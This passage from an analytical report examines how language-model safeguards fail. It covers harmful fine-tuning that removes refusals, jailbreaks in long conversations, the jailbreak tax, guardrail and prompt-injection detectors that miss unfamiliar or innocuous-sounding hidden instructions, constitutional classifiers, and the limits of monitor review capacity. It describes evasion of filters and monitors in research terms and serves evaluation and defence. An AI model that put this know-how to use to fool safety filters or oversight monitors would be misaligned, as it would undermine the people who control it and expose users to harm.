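where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For Qwen2.5-7B, they use σ = 0.003 and p = 0.9, which means that the guaranteed score falls to 50% when *D* is about 0.004. Random noise of that size, spread over more than 7 billion weights, moves the model a total distance of about 250. The model can therefore withstand random changes more than 60,000 times as large as the largest targeted change for which the theorem promises even a 50% score. Nearly all practical fine-tuning falls between the two, where the theorem offers no useful reassurance.

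Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, describe the basin as narrow because its width depends on the direction in which the weights move. Llama 2 7B stayed safe over a wide range when they moved its weights along the line between the versions with and without safety training, but it quickly became unsafe when they moved them in the direction that harmful fine-tuning takes.

The harmful direction lay at almost exactly a right angle to the safety-training line, and from this they infer that every direction at right angles to the line is suspect. That doesn't follow, because in a space with billions of dimensions almost every direction is nearly at right angles to the line, including the random ones that Peng and colleagues found to be safe over moderate distances. Penalising all such changes may still be a sensible precaution, since it would penalise changes in the harmful direction.

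### How much fine-tuning a model can withstand

Fine-tuning on harmful examples can remove refusals within a few weight updates. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 7B on 100 harmful questions with answers and tracked the attack success rate. It rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six, with more than half of the total rise between the second and fourth updates. The model's predictions for the first few tokens of a reply changed the most, as expected under the early-token account.

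Chen and colleagues found the same connection in Qwen2.5-7B. After ten updates on harmful examples, the model had learned to open its replies by agreeing. Moving the weights in the direction of that change made safety collapse quickly, while scores for knowledge, mathematics and programming held up. These other abilities have basins too, but fine-tuning can remove safety in a few updates without damaging them, leaving an attacker with a capable model that complies with harmful requests.

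The data are less complete for the number of harmful examples used in fine-tuning. Peng and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 0.2% for Llama 2 7B before fine-tuning, 85.2% after training on ten harmful examples, 90.2% after 50 and 95.4% after 100. Nearly all of the increase came between zero and ten examples, where they took no measurements. When they mixed 100 safe examples with the 100 harmful ones, the attack success rate stayed close to zero.

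Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on sets of 1,000 examples, varying the proportion that were harmful. The other examples taught an ordinary task. The table shows the share of unsafe answers after standard fine-tuning and after fine-tuning with AsFT, their method for keeping the weights inside the basin.

| Harmful examples in training data | Unsafe answers, ordinary fine-tuning | Unsafe answers, AsFT |
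|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 16.4% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 17.6% | 4.0% |
| 15% | 24.4% | 6.8% |
| 20% | 46.8% | 6.0% |

With ordinary fine-tuning, the failure rate jumps at the first step, barely changes at the next and nearly doubles at the last. There may be a threshold between 15% and 20%, but five data points are too few to distinguish one from an unlucky training run. AsFT kept the failure rate below 7% throughout.

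The proportion of harmful examples mattered more than their number. When Yang and colleagues held the proportion at 10% and increased the training set from 500 examples to 2,500, the rate of unsafe answers varied between 12.4% and 17.6% with no clear trend. The largest set, which had 250 harmful examples, led to 12.4% unsafe answers, while a set of 1,000 with only 200 harmful examples (20%) led to 46.8%. A developer who offers fine-tuning to customers would therefore gain little from capping only the number of harmful examples.

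Dilution may also explain why 100 harmful examples did much more damage in Peng and colleagues' experiment than in Yang and colleagues', although the two teams also used different training methods and judges.

Qi and colleagues note from earlier experiments that training on harmless data can weaken refusals too. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on one pass through a general instruction-following dataset, the basins were narrower and steeper in the direction the training had moved the model than in a random direction. The effect probably depends on what the harmless data contains, because in Yang and colleagues' test with no harmful examples, only 2.4% of answers were unsafe after training.

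Most of these measurements come from Llama 2 7B, which Meta released in 2023, so they are weak evidence of how many examples a 2026 frontier model could withstand. Keeping the weights private doesn't fully protect a model, because some companies sell fine-tuning as a service. Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's service to fine-tune a GPT model to produce harmful text for their 2025 experiments, and the model then gave harmful answers to every request in four standard collections. They report only the final failure rate, not how it rose during fine-tuning.

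### Long conversations

OpenAI, which has access to an enormous number of real conversations, said in August 2025 that its safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions. Its statement doesn't describe how reliability changes as a conversation gets longer, so the safeguards could be weakening gradually or failing suddenly.

In *SafeDialBench*, Cao, Jing and colleagues (2025) measured how the safety of models' replies changes over short conversations. They used 4,053 conversations of three to ten turns in English and Chinese, built around seven kinds of jailbreak. They tested 19 models, mostly open ones with 6 to 34 billion parameters, and a language model scored the safety of each reply from 1 to 10. When the jailbreak used arguments built on false premises, the scores fluctuated for the first three turns and dropped markedly after the fourth. The drop was largest for aggression and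 for ethics, which here covers encouraging self-harm and abuse.

The experiment can't separate the effect of a conversation's length from that of its content, so it doesn't show that refusal training lasts about four turns. People wrote the user's side and steered each conversation towards a harmful goal, so later turns tended to ask for worse things. If the writers usually reached the real request at around the fifth turn, the scores would drop there even if length had no effect.

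Each tested model also received the earlier turns of a conversation between a person and another model, such as GPT-4, and wrote only the next reply. If the other model had already begun to comply, its replies resembled the harmful openings in Qi and colleagues' experiments. The tendency towards consistency that Lyu and colleagues describe might apply across turns as well as within a reply, but none of these experiments tests that directly.

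A tester could isolate the effect of conversation length by keeping the harmful request the same and varying the number of harmless turns before it, with the model writing its own replies. Some of the conversations would need to run to hundreds of turns, because ten is short for someone who talks to a chatbot every evening.

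## How harmful is the output when a safeguard fails?

When a safeguard fails, the model's answer may contain a few general facts from an encyclopaedia or a complete, workable plan. An attack success rate (ASR) counts each of them as one success. To compare safeguards whose failures differ in severity, a tester can multiply how often a safeguard fails by how severe its failures are on average:

expected harm per request = failure rate × average severity of failures

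Suppose one safeguard fails on 1% of harmful requests with an average severity of 100, and another fails on 5% with an average severity of 5. The expected harm per request is 1.0 for the first and 0.25 for the second, so the second safeguard's failures cause a quarter as much harm even though they are five times as frequent.

Researchers often measure only the failure rate. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Of these, 66 reported an attack success rate (ASR) and only 21 reported a harm score. Wan and colleagues also point out that "success" can mean either that the model did what the request asked or that its output could cause harm. A model that responds to a request for fake news with a headline about a pizza-powered Tesla has arguably complied, but the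 headline is unlikely to harm anyone.

The choice between the two meanings can change a comparison between models. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), which tests GPT-4o and a Claude model, automated judges put the success rates at 60.9% for one model and 40.0% for the other. When people counted only answers with actionable harmful content, the rates were 45.8% and 0.0%. The first model had 49 failures of critical severity and the second had none. (Part of the drop came from a judge that counted some refusals as successes.)

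### When expected harm misleads

In an average, many small harms can count as much as one enormous harm. Suppose a model receives a million harmful requests. It responds to one in ten with an insult, which has a severity of 1. Each request also has a one in a million chance of producing usable help with a pandemic weapon, which has a severity of 1,000. The insults add 0.1 to the expected harm per request and the weapon adds 0.001, so a developer who wanted to minimise expected harm would work on the insults first. But the chance that the model gives usable help with the weapon at least once in the million requests is about 63%.

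In principle, a higher severity score for the weapon would correct the ranking. If the score is ten million instead of 1,000, the weapon adds 10 to the expected harm and the ranking reverses. But nobody can estimate that severity to within a factor of a hundred. It is more practical to set a separate limit on the probability of extreme failures, and to use expected harm only for comparing less extreme ones.

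Many severity scales can't express large differences in harm because they have only a handful of grades, such as 0 to 3, and the numbers only put the grades in order. Suppose one safeguard's failures all score 2, while half of another's score 0 and half score 3. The first has the higher average score, 2 compared with 1.5. But if the four grades stood for harms of 0, 1, 10 and 100, the second safeguard's failures would be five times as harmful on average.

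Scales also differ in what they grade. Some combine how bad the harm would be with how likely it is. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) describes a scheme that rates each from 1 to 7 and bases the likelihood on the particular user. Advice to take on major debt gets the highest likelihood rating if the user has no income, although the same advice might not harm a wealthy person.

### Training a model to fail more mildly

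Refusal training teaches a model to either answer a request in full or decline it, so a model that misjudges a harmful request tends to give a complete answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two prompts about igniting pyrotechnic material from a distance. Both ask for the same information, but one reads like an engineering exercise and the other opens with "Tell me how". OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model with refusal training, answered the first with a complete design and refused the second in one sentence.

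OpenAI introduced an alternative, safe-completion training, with GPT-5 in August 2025. It scores the model's answer instead of sorting requests into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The model first learns to choose between three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests safe alternatives. It then practises on further prompts, and two other models score each of its answers from 0 to 1, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The reward is the product:

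reward = helpfulness × safety

A severe violation has a safety score of 0, so it earns nothing however helpful it is. A borderline violation scores somewhere in between. Some made-up scores show how this works:

- A detailed answer that clearly breaks the rules scores 1 × 0 = 0.
- A bare refusal scores 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.
- General guidance without dangerous detail scores 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.
- An answer with slightly too much detail scores 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

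General guidance scores highest, as intended, but the answer with slightly too much detail still scores more than four times as high as the bare refusal. Training on scores like these would push a model strongly away from severe violations and less strongly away from minor ones.

In response to the first pyrotechnics prompt, GPT-5 withheld the figures, pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered a circuit template without numbers. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a summary for general readers, explains that when training doesn't force models to choose between complying and refusing, they are more conservative about risky content even when they do comply.

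### Did the failures become milder?

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The controlled pair resembled o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, and differed only in whether the safety training used refusals or safe-completions. The other pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking (the reasoning version of GPT-5), also differed in many other ways. Each model gave four answers to each of about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. One automated grader marked every answer as safe or unsafe under OpenAI's policy, and another, which didn't see the policy, rated the answer's potential harm as negligible, low, moderate or high.

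In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made answers safer when the user's intent was unclear, but made little difference to safety on clearly benign or clearly malicious prompts. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 for all three kinds of intent, with gains of 9 percentage points on unclear prompts and 10 on malicious ones. In both pairs, the remaining unsafe answers were less severe.

Yuan and colleagues ran a separate test with 620 prompts related to biological risk. Among GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers, 14.7% had moderate or high severity (11.0% moderate and 3.7% high), compared with 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers.

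The share of unsafe answers that are moderately or severely harmful can fall just because a model adds mild failures, even if it keeps all its severe ones. But GPT-5 Thinking gave fewer unsafe answers overall than o3, so its rate of moderate or severe failures per prompt must have been more than 65% lower. It is unclear how much of that reduction came from safe-completion training, because the two models differ in many other ways. In the controlled pair, the failure rate on biology prompts was about the same with either kind of training, so any reduction in harm there came only from failures being milder.

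Human reviewers also compared the models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. Three to five of them rated each pair of answers without knowing which model wrote which, using their own judgement instead of OpenAI's policy. In the controlled pair of models, they rated about 13% of answers unsafe or borderline unsafe after refusal training and 10% after safe-completion training, and the clearly unsafe share fell by a third. For o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the figures were about 15% and 10%, and the clearly unsafe share halved.

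In both pairs, clearly unsafe answers fell slightly faster than unsafe answers as a whole, so the remaining failures were somewhat milder. The rounded figures suggest that more of the improvement came from fewer failures than from milder ones, so the human ratings support a weaker version of the claim than the biology result does.

In one contrary result from the controlled pair, safe-completion training slightly increased failures on malicious requests about illicit activity. Yuan and colleagues argue that the extra failures probably did little harm, which is plausible because the reward penalises minor violations only lightly. A few more vague answers about shoplifting may be worth accepting if there are fewer detailed ones. This is less clear for weapons, where someone might be able to combine several vague answers into a useful one.

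OpenAI trained the models, wrote the policy, chose the prompts and built the automated graders. The human reviewers' ratings are the most independent evidence, although OpenAI also recruited the reviewers.

### Tests from outside OpenAI

In October 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published much less favourable test results. Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* reports that the group sent 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse to GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o. It judged 63 of GPT-5's answers harmful, compared with 52 of GPT-4o's. The group concluded that safe-completion prevents unsafe output less well than refusal did, according to MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025).

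The test doesn't establish that conclusion. GPT-5 and GPT-4o differ in far more than their safety training, and if the answers were independent, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 11 answers about one time in six. GPT-5 also encouraged users to continue the conversation in 99% of its answers, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. Chance can't explain that difference, but safe-completion training rewards offers of safe alternatives, so we should expect some invitations to continue, and whether they do harm depends on what the model says next.

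The CCDH found that GPT-5 often placed warnings right beside the risky content. A reader who wants the content can skip the warning, so an automated grader that rated responses as less harmful because they included warnings would underestimate the harm. Yuan and colleagues' published instructions to their severity grader don't mention warnings.

*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tests safe completion with sets of prompts that pair the same task with different apparent intents. Models that looked safe on average behaved inconsistently within a set, and minor rewording could reverse their behaviour, much as it did for o3 in the pyrotechnics example. A model trained to give partial answers can therefore still change suddenly from one kind of answer to another. Some abstract answers were also unsafe, so leaving out operational detail doesn't guarantee a mild failure.

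### Does a jailbroken model give worse answers?

Severity also depends on whether the answer is correct. Only an expert can judge a set of bomb instructions, and to find out whether the jailbreak made them worse, the expert would also need to see what the same model would have written without safeguards. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models to decline questions about biology or mathematics. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school mathematics problems to mention subjects such as bombs, which triggered the model's existing refusals. (They kept only problems that the model could still solve when the bombs became unicorns or something equally harmless.)

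They then applied eight jailbreaks and measured the loss of accuracy, which they called the jailbreak tax:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

Normal accuracy is the model's score before anyone made it refuse, and jailbroken accuracy counts only the questions on which the jailbreak got an answer. A tax of 0% means the attacker gets the model's full ability, and a tax of 100% means every answer is wrong.

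The tax, which is the share of its normal accuracy that a model loses when jailbroken, ranged from almost zero to 92%. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of the school mathematics problems, so the highest tax in one set of tests, 91%, left it solving about 8%. Attacks that used another model to rewrite the prompt tended to reduce accuracy the most. An instruction that cancelled the ban on answering didn't reduce accuracy, so the loss came from the jailbreaks and not from the training or instructions that made the model refuse.

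A jailbreak's success rate did not predict how much it reduced the model's accuracy. Two jailbreaks on Claude 3.5 Haiku got answers to more than 99% of the reworded problems, yet accuracy fell by up to 26%. Wrong answers could also look convincing. In one example, a jailbroken model showed detailed working but answered 7 kilograms instead of 20. A judge that looked only for specific, confident answers would count that as a complete success for the attacker.

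Models whose weights have been altered to remove refusals can also perform measurably worse than the originals, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*.

The tax gives the developer some protection, because an attacker who gets past the safeguards reaches a less capable model. In 2025, there was some reason to expect this protection to last. Nikolić and colleagues found that the tax was about as large for Llama 3.1 405B as for the versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and that harder mathematics problems didn't consistently change it.

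### A cushion that shrinks as models improve

Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic reached a different conclusion in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026). They tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models with five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. Many of the jailbreaks came from experienced attackers who had worked against real safeguards. For each jailbreak and set of questions, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. They measured the normal score the same way, without a jailbreak.

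Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average. Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost 7.7% when set to reason for as long as possible. The table shows averages of the published scores over the five sets of questions.

| Model | Normal accuracy | Jailbroken accuracy | Average relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61% | 41% | 33% |
| Sonnet 4 | 68% | 52% | 24% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 57% | 19% |
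| Opus 4.5 | 78% | 68% | 12% |
| Opus 4.6 | 78% | 69% | 11% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum reasoning | 84% | 76% | 8% |

Most of the loss in the last row comes from one set of questions, about planning DNA cloning experiments, where accuracy fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. The average loss on the other four sets was about 3.5%.

Jailbreaks generally reduced performance more on questions that required more reasoning. The average loss across all the models was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 12.0% on a set that mostly tests recall of biological facts. Zhu and colleagues suggest that processing a complicated jailbreak takes up some of the capacity a model needs for reasoning, and that small errors then accumulate across steps. They didn't test that explanation, and five sets of questions aren't enough to separate the effect of reasoning from that of other differences, such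 as question length.

The two studies disagree about whether the jailbreak tax is smaller for larger models, but they tested different attacks. In 19 of the 28 jailbreaks in the Anthropic study, the request was encoded, and the weaker models often failed to decode it. More capable models can decode more of these requests, so the tax falls. The Anthropic study didn't include attacks that use another model to rewrite the request, which had some of the highest taxes in Nikolić and colleagues' experiments. Those attacks might still have a high tax on a 2026 model.

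But an attacker who can choose between jailbreaks has little reason to use one that makes the model much less accurate. The most effective attack on Anthropic's filters, called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2% at maximum reasoning. It got past the filter on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts, depending on the model. Most of the other jailbreaks hardly ever got past it, so the average loss of 7.7% gives a lot of weight to attacks that the filter would have stopped. The small loss also fits the UK AI Security Institute's finding that universal jailbreaks produce answers nearly as accurate as those from a model without safeguards.

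As models improve, an attacker gets more accurate answers, both because the models are more accurate to begin with and because jailbreaking reduces their accuracy less. Between the first and last rows of the table, normal accuracy rises by 22 percentage points, while jailbroken accuracy rises by 36 points, nearly doubling. If severity were proportional to accuracy, a developer would have to cut the failure rate by almost half to keep the expected harm the same.

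For a plan with several steps, severity could grow much faster than the model's accuracy on each step. If the model must get five steps right independently, 41% accuracy per step gives about a 1% chance of a correct plan, and 76% gives about 25%. These figures are only illustrative, because real attackers can check and correct some steps.

Jailbreaks may also reduce a model's performance on longer tasks. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues gave a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training 30 open-ended biology tasks that required searching the web and delegating work to other agents. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by 40% on average, compared with 8% to 15% on single questions. The researchers had adapted the jailbreaks to these tasks fairly crudely, and the model often stopped using the code partway through, which a monitor could have noticed. A more skilled attacker might preserve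 more of the model's performance.

Zhu and colleagues used harmless questions as stand-ins for dangerous ones and tested only Anthropic's models. Bias in Anthropic's favour is less of a concern, though, because the result is unwelcome for a company that wants to reassure people about its safeguards. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on the jailbreak tax in a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release) without measuring it for the particular model, jailbreak and task.

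## How do filters and monitors fail when inputs change?

Filters and monitors give higher scores to inputs that look more like attacks, and the operator chooses the threshold above which they act. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that score above the threshold, and the detection rate is the share of attacks that do. Operators usually set the false positive rate first, because harmless inputs far outnumber attacks and false alarms annoy customers. The detection rate then depends on how well the scores separate attacks from harmless inputs.

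Suppose the scores of harmless inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 3.09 gives false alarms on 0.1% of them. If the scores of attacks follow a bell curve of the same width centred on *m*, the share of attacks that the detector misses is

Φ(3.09 − m)

where Φ(x) is again the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The last column of the table shows the misses at a threshold of 2.33, which gives ten times as many false alarms.

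| Centre of attack scores | Missed at 0.1% false alarms | Missed at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 18% | 5% |
| 3 | 54% | 25% |
| 2 | 86% | 63% |

If attacks steadily become harder to tell from harmless inputs, protection falls along an S-shaped curve. Reducing the separation between the two from 5 to 4 adds 15 percentage points to the miss rate, and reducing it from 4 to 3 adds another 36. A lower threshold delays the steep part of the curve but doesn't remove it. As in the earlier example of breaking points in conversations, the curve is a slope rather than a single jump only because individual attacks differ.

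Harmless inputs can change too. If a new group of customers asks ordinary questions that score 1 on average instead of 0, false alarms rise from 0.1% to 1.8%. If the operator raises the threshold to get rid of these extra false alarms, the monitor will miss more attacks.

### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

Real scores rarely follow bell curves, and nobody knows how future attacks will score, but a tester can still compare a filter's results on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, did this with ten publicly downloadable filters, called guardrail models. Of the 1,445 prompts, 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new, mostly harmful requests presented as business or research questions.

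Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate overall, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%.

Part of each drop in accuracy comes from a change in the mix of prompts. More than a third of the public prompts were harmless, compared with about 7% of the new ones, so even a filter that let everything through would have been less accurate on the new set. Young's totals let us separate out the harmful prompts. The ranges in the table cover every possible result on the ten harmless prompts in the new set.

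| Guardrail | Drop in accuracy | Harmful public prompts flagged | Harmful new prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57 points | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 46 points | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 38 points | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 28 points | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26 points | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The three most accurate guardrails lost much of their protection. LlamaGuard-3-8B lost almost none because it flagged few harmful prompts of either kind. Nearly all of its 26-point drop comes from the mix of prompts.

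The cause of the real drops is less clear. The guardrails may have been trained on the public prompts, or the new prompts may simply be harder to judge. In one, the user claims to work for a vendor and asks how to get access to the vendor database, which a real vendor might also ask. Young wrote the new prompts to test particular weaknesses, so they don't represent the attacks a guardrail would typically face. But they are good evidence that a high score on public prompts is a poor predictor of performance on unfamiliar ones.

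Young also varied the instructions given to five of the guardrails, using seven prompt templates. Qwen3Guard's accuracy stayed between 85.8% and 86.8%, while ShieldGemma-2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. Qwen3Guard was the steadiest of the five but had the largest drop on new prompts, which counts against Young's suggestion that steadiness across templates may be a sign that a guardrail copes well with new inputs.

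Two guardrails sometimes answered the prompt instead of giving a verdict. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of cases and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. The request then goes through if the surrounding software treats a missing verdict as "safe", while the user gets a false alarm if the software treats it as "unsafe".

### Misses that look safe

Prompt injection detectors score emails, documents and web pages before a model reads them. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) set the threshold of each of three published detectors to give a 1% false alarm rate on ordinary prompts, then changed the attacks without changing the thresholds. The table shows the share of attacks the detectors missed.

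| Detector | Jailbreaks | Injections typed as prompts | Harmful text hidden in documents | Task changes hidden in documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 14% | 55% | 65% | 69% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, larger version | 1% | 53% | 22% | 69% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, smaller version | 8% | 84% | 90% | 97% |

The second column is the baseline, because Biswas set the detectors' thresholds using the same collection. Even there, all three detectors missed more than half of the attacks. They did much better on jailbreaks, so a change of inputs doesn't always make detection worse. The last column covers instructions that override the user's task but contain nothing harmful, such as an order to reply only in emoji. Biswas's follow-up experiments suggest that the detectors react to harmful or suspicious wording and often miss instructions that sound innocent.

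On average, missed attacks scored between about 0.001 and 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1. These low scores make the errors look confident, partly because, as Biswas acknowledges, a missed attack must score below the threshold, and the thresholds were only 0.004 to 0.028. But the average missed attack scored at most half the threshold, and sometimes a thirtieth of it, so an operator who sent borderline cases to a person for checking would catch few of these attacks.

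A detector could still be useful if most of the attacks it missed would have failed anyway. Biswas tested this by running the document attacks against two small open models with no other defence. For the two larger detectors, missed attacks succeeded 39% to 44% of the time and caught ones 37% to 46% of the time, so the detectors weren't selectively stopping the dangerous attacks. They missed 53% to 68% of the attacks that worked.

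An average over all inputs can hide a detector's failure on attacks. Calibration error measures how far a detector's scores are from the true frequency of attacks, and a low value is supposed to mean that an operator can trust the scores. For harmful text hidden in documents, the larger Prompt-Guard-2 had a calibration error of only 0.062 over all inputs, but 0.907 on the attacks alone. Harmless documents outnumbered attacks by about 13 to one, so their correctly low scores dominated the average.

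### When moving the threshold doesn't help

An operator can repair a misplaced threshold by moving it, but only if attacks and harmless inputs still get different scores. In the bell-curve example with attacks centred on 2, a threshold of 1 catches 84% of attacks but also flags 16% of harmless inputs. No other threshold gives a better balance between the two rates, so the operator needs a better detector to improve on it.

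Testers measure this separation with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. On attacks that hid a change of task in a document, ProtectAI-v2 had an AUROC of 0.42, slightly worse than guessing. At its original threshold, it caught 31% of these attacks but also flagged 40% of the harmless documents. When Biswas reset the threshold to bring false alarms down to 1%, ProtectAI-v2 missed 99% of the attacks.

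For a fourth detector, Biswas asked a small language model whether each input contained an injection. It had an AUROC of 0.91 on the same attacks, but at its original threshold it missed 80.5% of them while flagging only 0.1% of harmless documents. Moving the threshold would help, but perhaps not by much. If the scores for attacks and harmless documents followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUROC would still miss about two-thirds of attacks when set to flag 1% of harmless documents. Biswas's conclusion that only the threshold was wrong is therefore probably too optimistic.

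An operator also can't use how unusual the new attacks look to predict how badly a detector will do. Biswas trained a classifier to tell the original attacks from the new ones, and it did so almost perfectly for every new type, including the jailbreaks that the detectors handled well.

### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are the filters with the most published testing. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained them on examples that a language model wrote from a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content. One filter scores the user's input, and another scores the model's answer as it appears and can stop it partway through.

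In the first of two separate sets of results from this work, about 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype, trying to get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all ten, but the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. In the bell-curve example, a threshold that flagged 44% of ordinary traffic would miss only 3% of attacks centred on 2, compared with 86% at the usual threshold, so the prototype's strictness may explain much of its resistance to attack.

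Sharma and colleagues also tested a more usable version, which covered chemical weapons. It blocked over 95% of jailbreaks of types left out of its training, while the model alone blocked 14%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000. They chose thresholds that caught as many jailbreaks as possible while keeping false alarms under fixed limits. However, they tested this version with a prepared set of jailbreaks, and the people who spent 3,000 hours attacking the prototype never attacked it.

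Protection also varied between questions. Testers submitted 113 reports of possible jailbreaks of the prototype. More than 30 contained a reasonably detailed answer to the easiest question, compared with four for the hardest. One report seemed at first to describe a universal jailbreak. In fact, the filter had correctly flagged the answers, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after each flag.

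*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes three successors. Further testing had shown that the original design could miss exchanges whose harmful meaning was clear only when the question and answer were read together. Lowering the threshold is a poor remedy because each half looks harmless when scored separately. The successors read both halves together. In the table, a jailbreak counts as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as that of a model without safeguards.

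| System | Serious jailbreaks | Testers' queries | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer scored separately | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer scored together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cheap first check added | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the production version, and none of them found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. It also refused only one in 2,000 ordinary requests. Together, these results are strong evidence that a filter can be hard to break without refusing many ordinary requests.

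The ranking of the systems is less certain because the counts are small. If the production version were no better than the original design, we would expect about 3.7 serious jailbreaks in 198,000 queries, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The target questions and testers' pay also differed for some of the systems.

A low rate per query doesn't show how well a filter withstands the best attackers, either. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the paid testing programme used automated tools and substantial effort to find universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues described earlier, one attack also got past Anthropic's filter nearly every time.

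### The jailbreak of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters against misuse in cybersecurity. Three days later, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others had tested the model's safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. It also said that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrower jailbreaks.

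Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers found a narrow jailbreak that made the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. When the US government learned of this, it imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

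Anthropic considers the jailbreak minor because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration. It had also set the filter's score threshold low enough to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". An attack that gets slightly past the filter should therefore unlock only those requests, while the dangerous ones stay blocked. On Anthropic's account, this jailbreak did no more than that. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but other developers could check the comparison with weaker models.

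The repair took less than three weeks. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. The new filter also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. A blocked user gets an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a false alarm is less disruptive than a refusal would be.

The 99% figure applies to one known technique. It is evidence that Anthropic fixed that weakness, but weak evidence about how the filter would handle a new technique, because Young's results show how much worse a filter can do on unfamiliar prompts. A better test would use variants of the technique that Anthropic hadn't seen when it trained the filter. Anthropic says that researchers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong.

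Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update in August cut the number of biology questions diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. If an operator made such a cut only by raising the filter's threshold, more attacks would get through. In the bell-curve example, cutting the false-alarm rate by 85%, from 0.1% to 0.015%, raises the miss rate for attacks centred on 4 from 18% to 35%. A better-trained filter can avoid some or all of that increase, so a fall in false alarms is hard to interpret without measuring missed attacks again.

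### What is different about monitors

Anthropic also started keeping Fable 5 users' data for 30 days so that it could look for jailbreaks after they happened. This kind of monitor can link several suspicious conversations, but by then the user may already have the answer. When someone discovers a new jailbreak technique, the developer can also search the stored conversations for earlier uses that the monitor missed.

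Monitors usually depend on reviewers, who have limited time. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, and its monitor's scores follow the same bell curves as before. A threshold of 3.09 produces about 1,000 false alarms a day. If reviewers can read only 200 conversations a day and start with the highest scores, the effective threshold rises to 3.54, and the miss rate for attacks centred on 4 rises from 18% to 32%.

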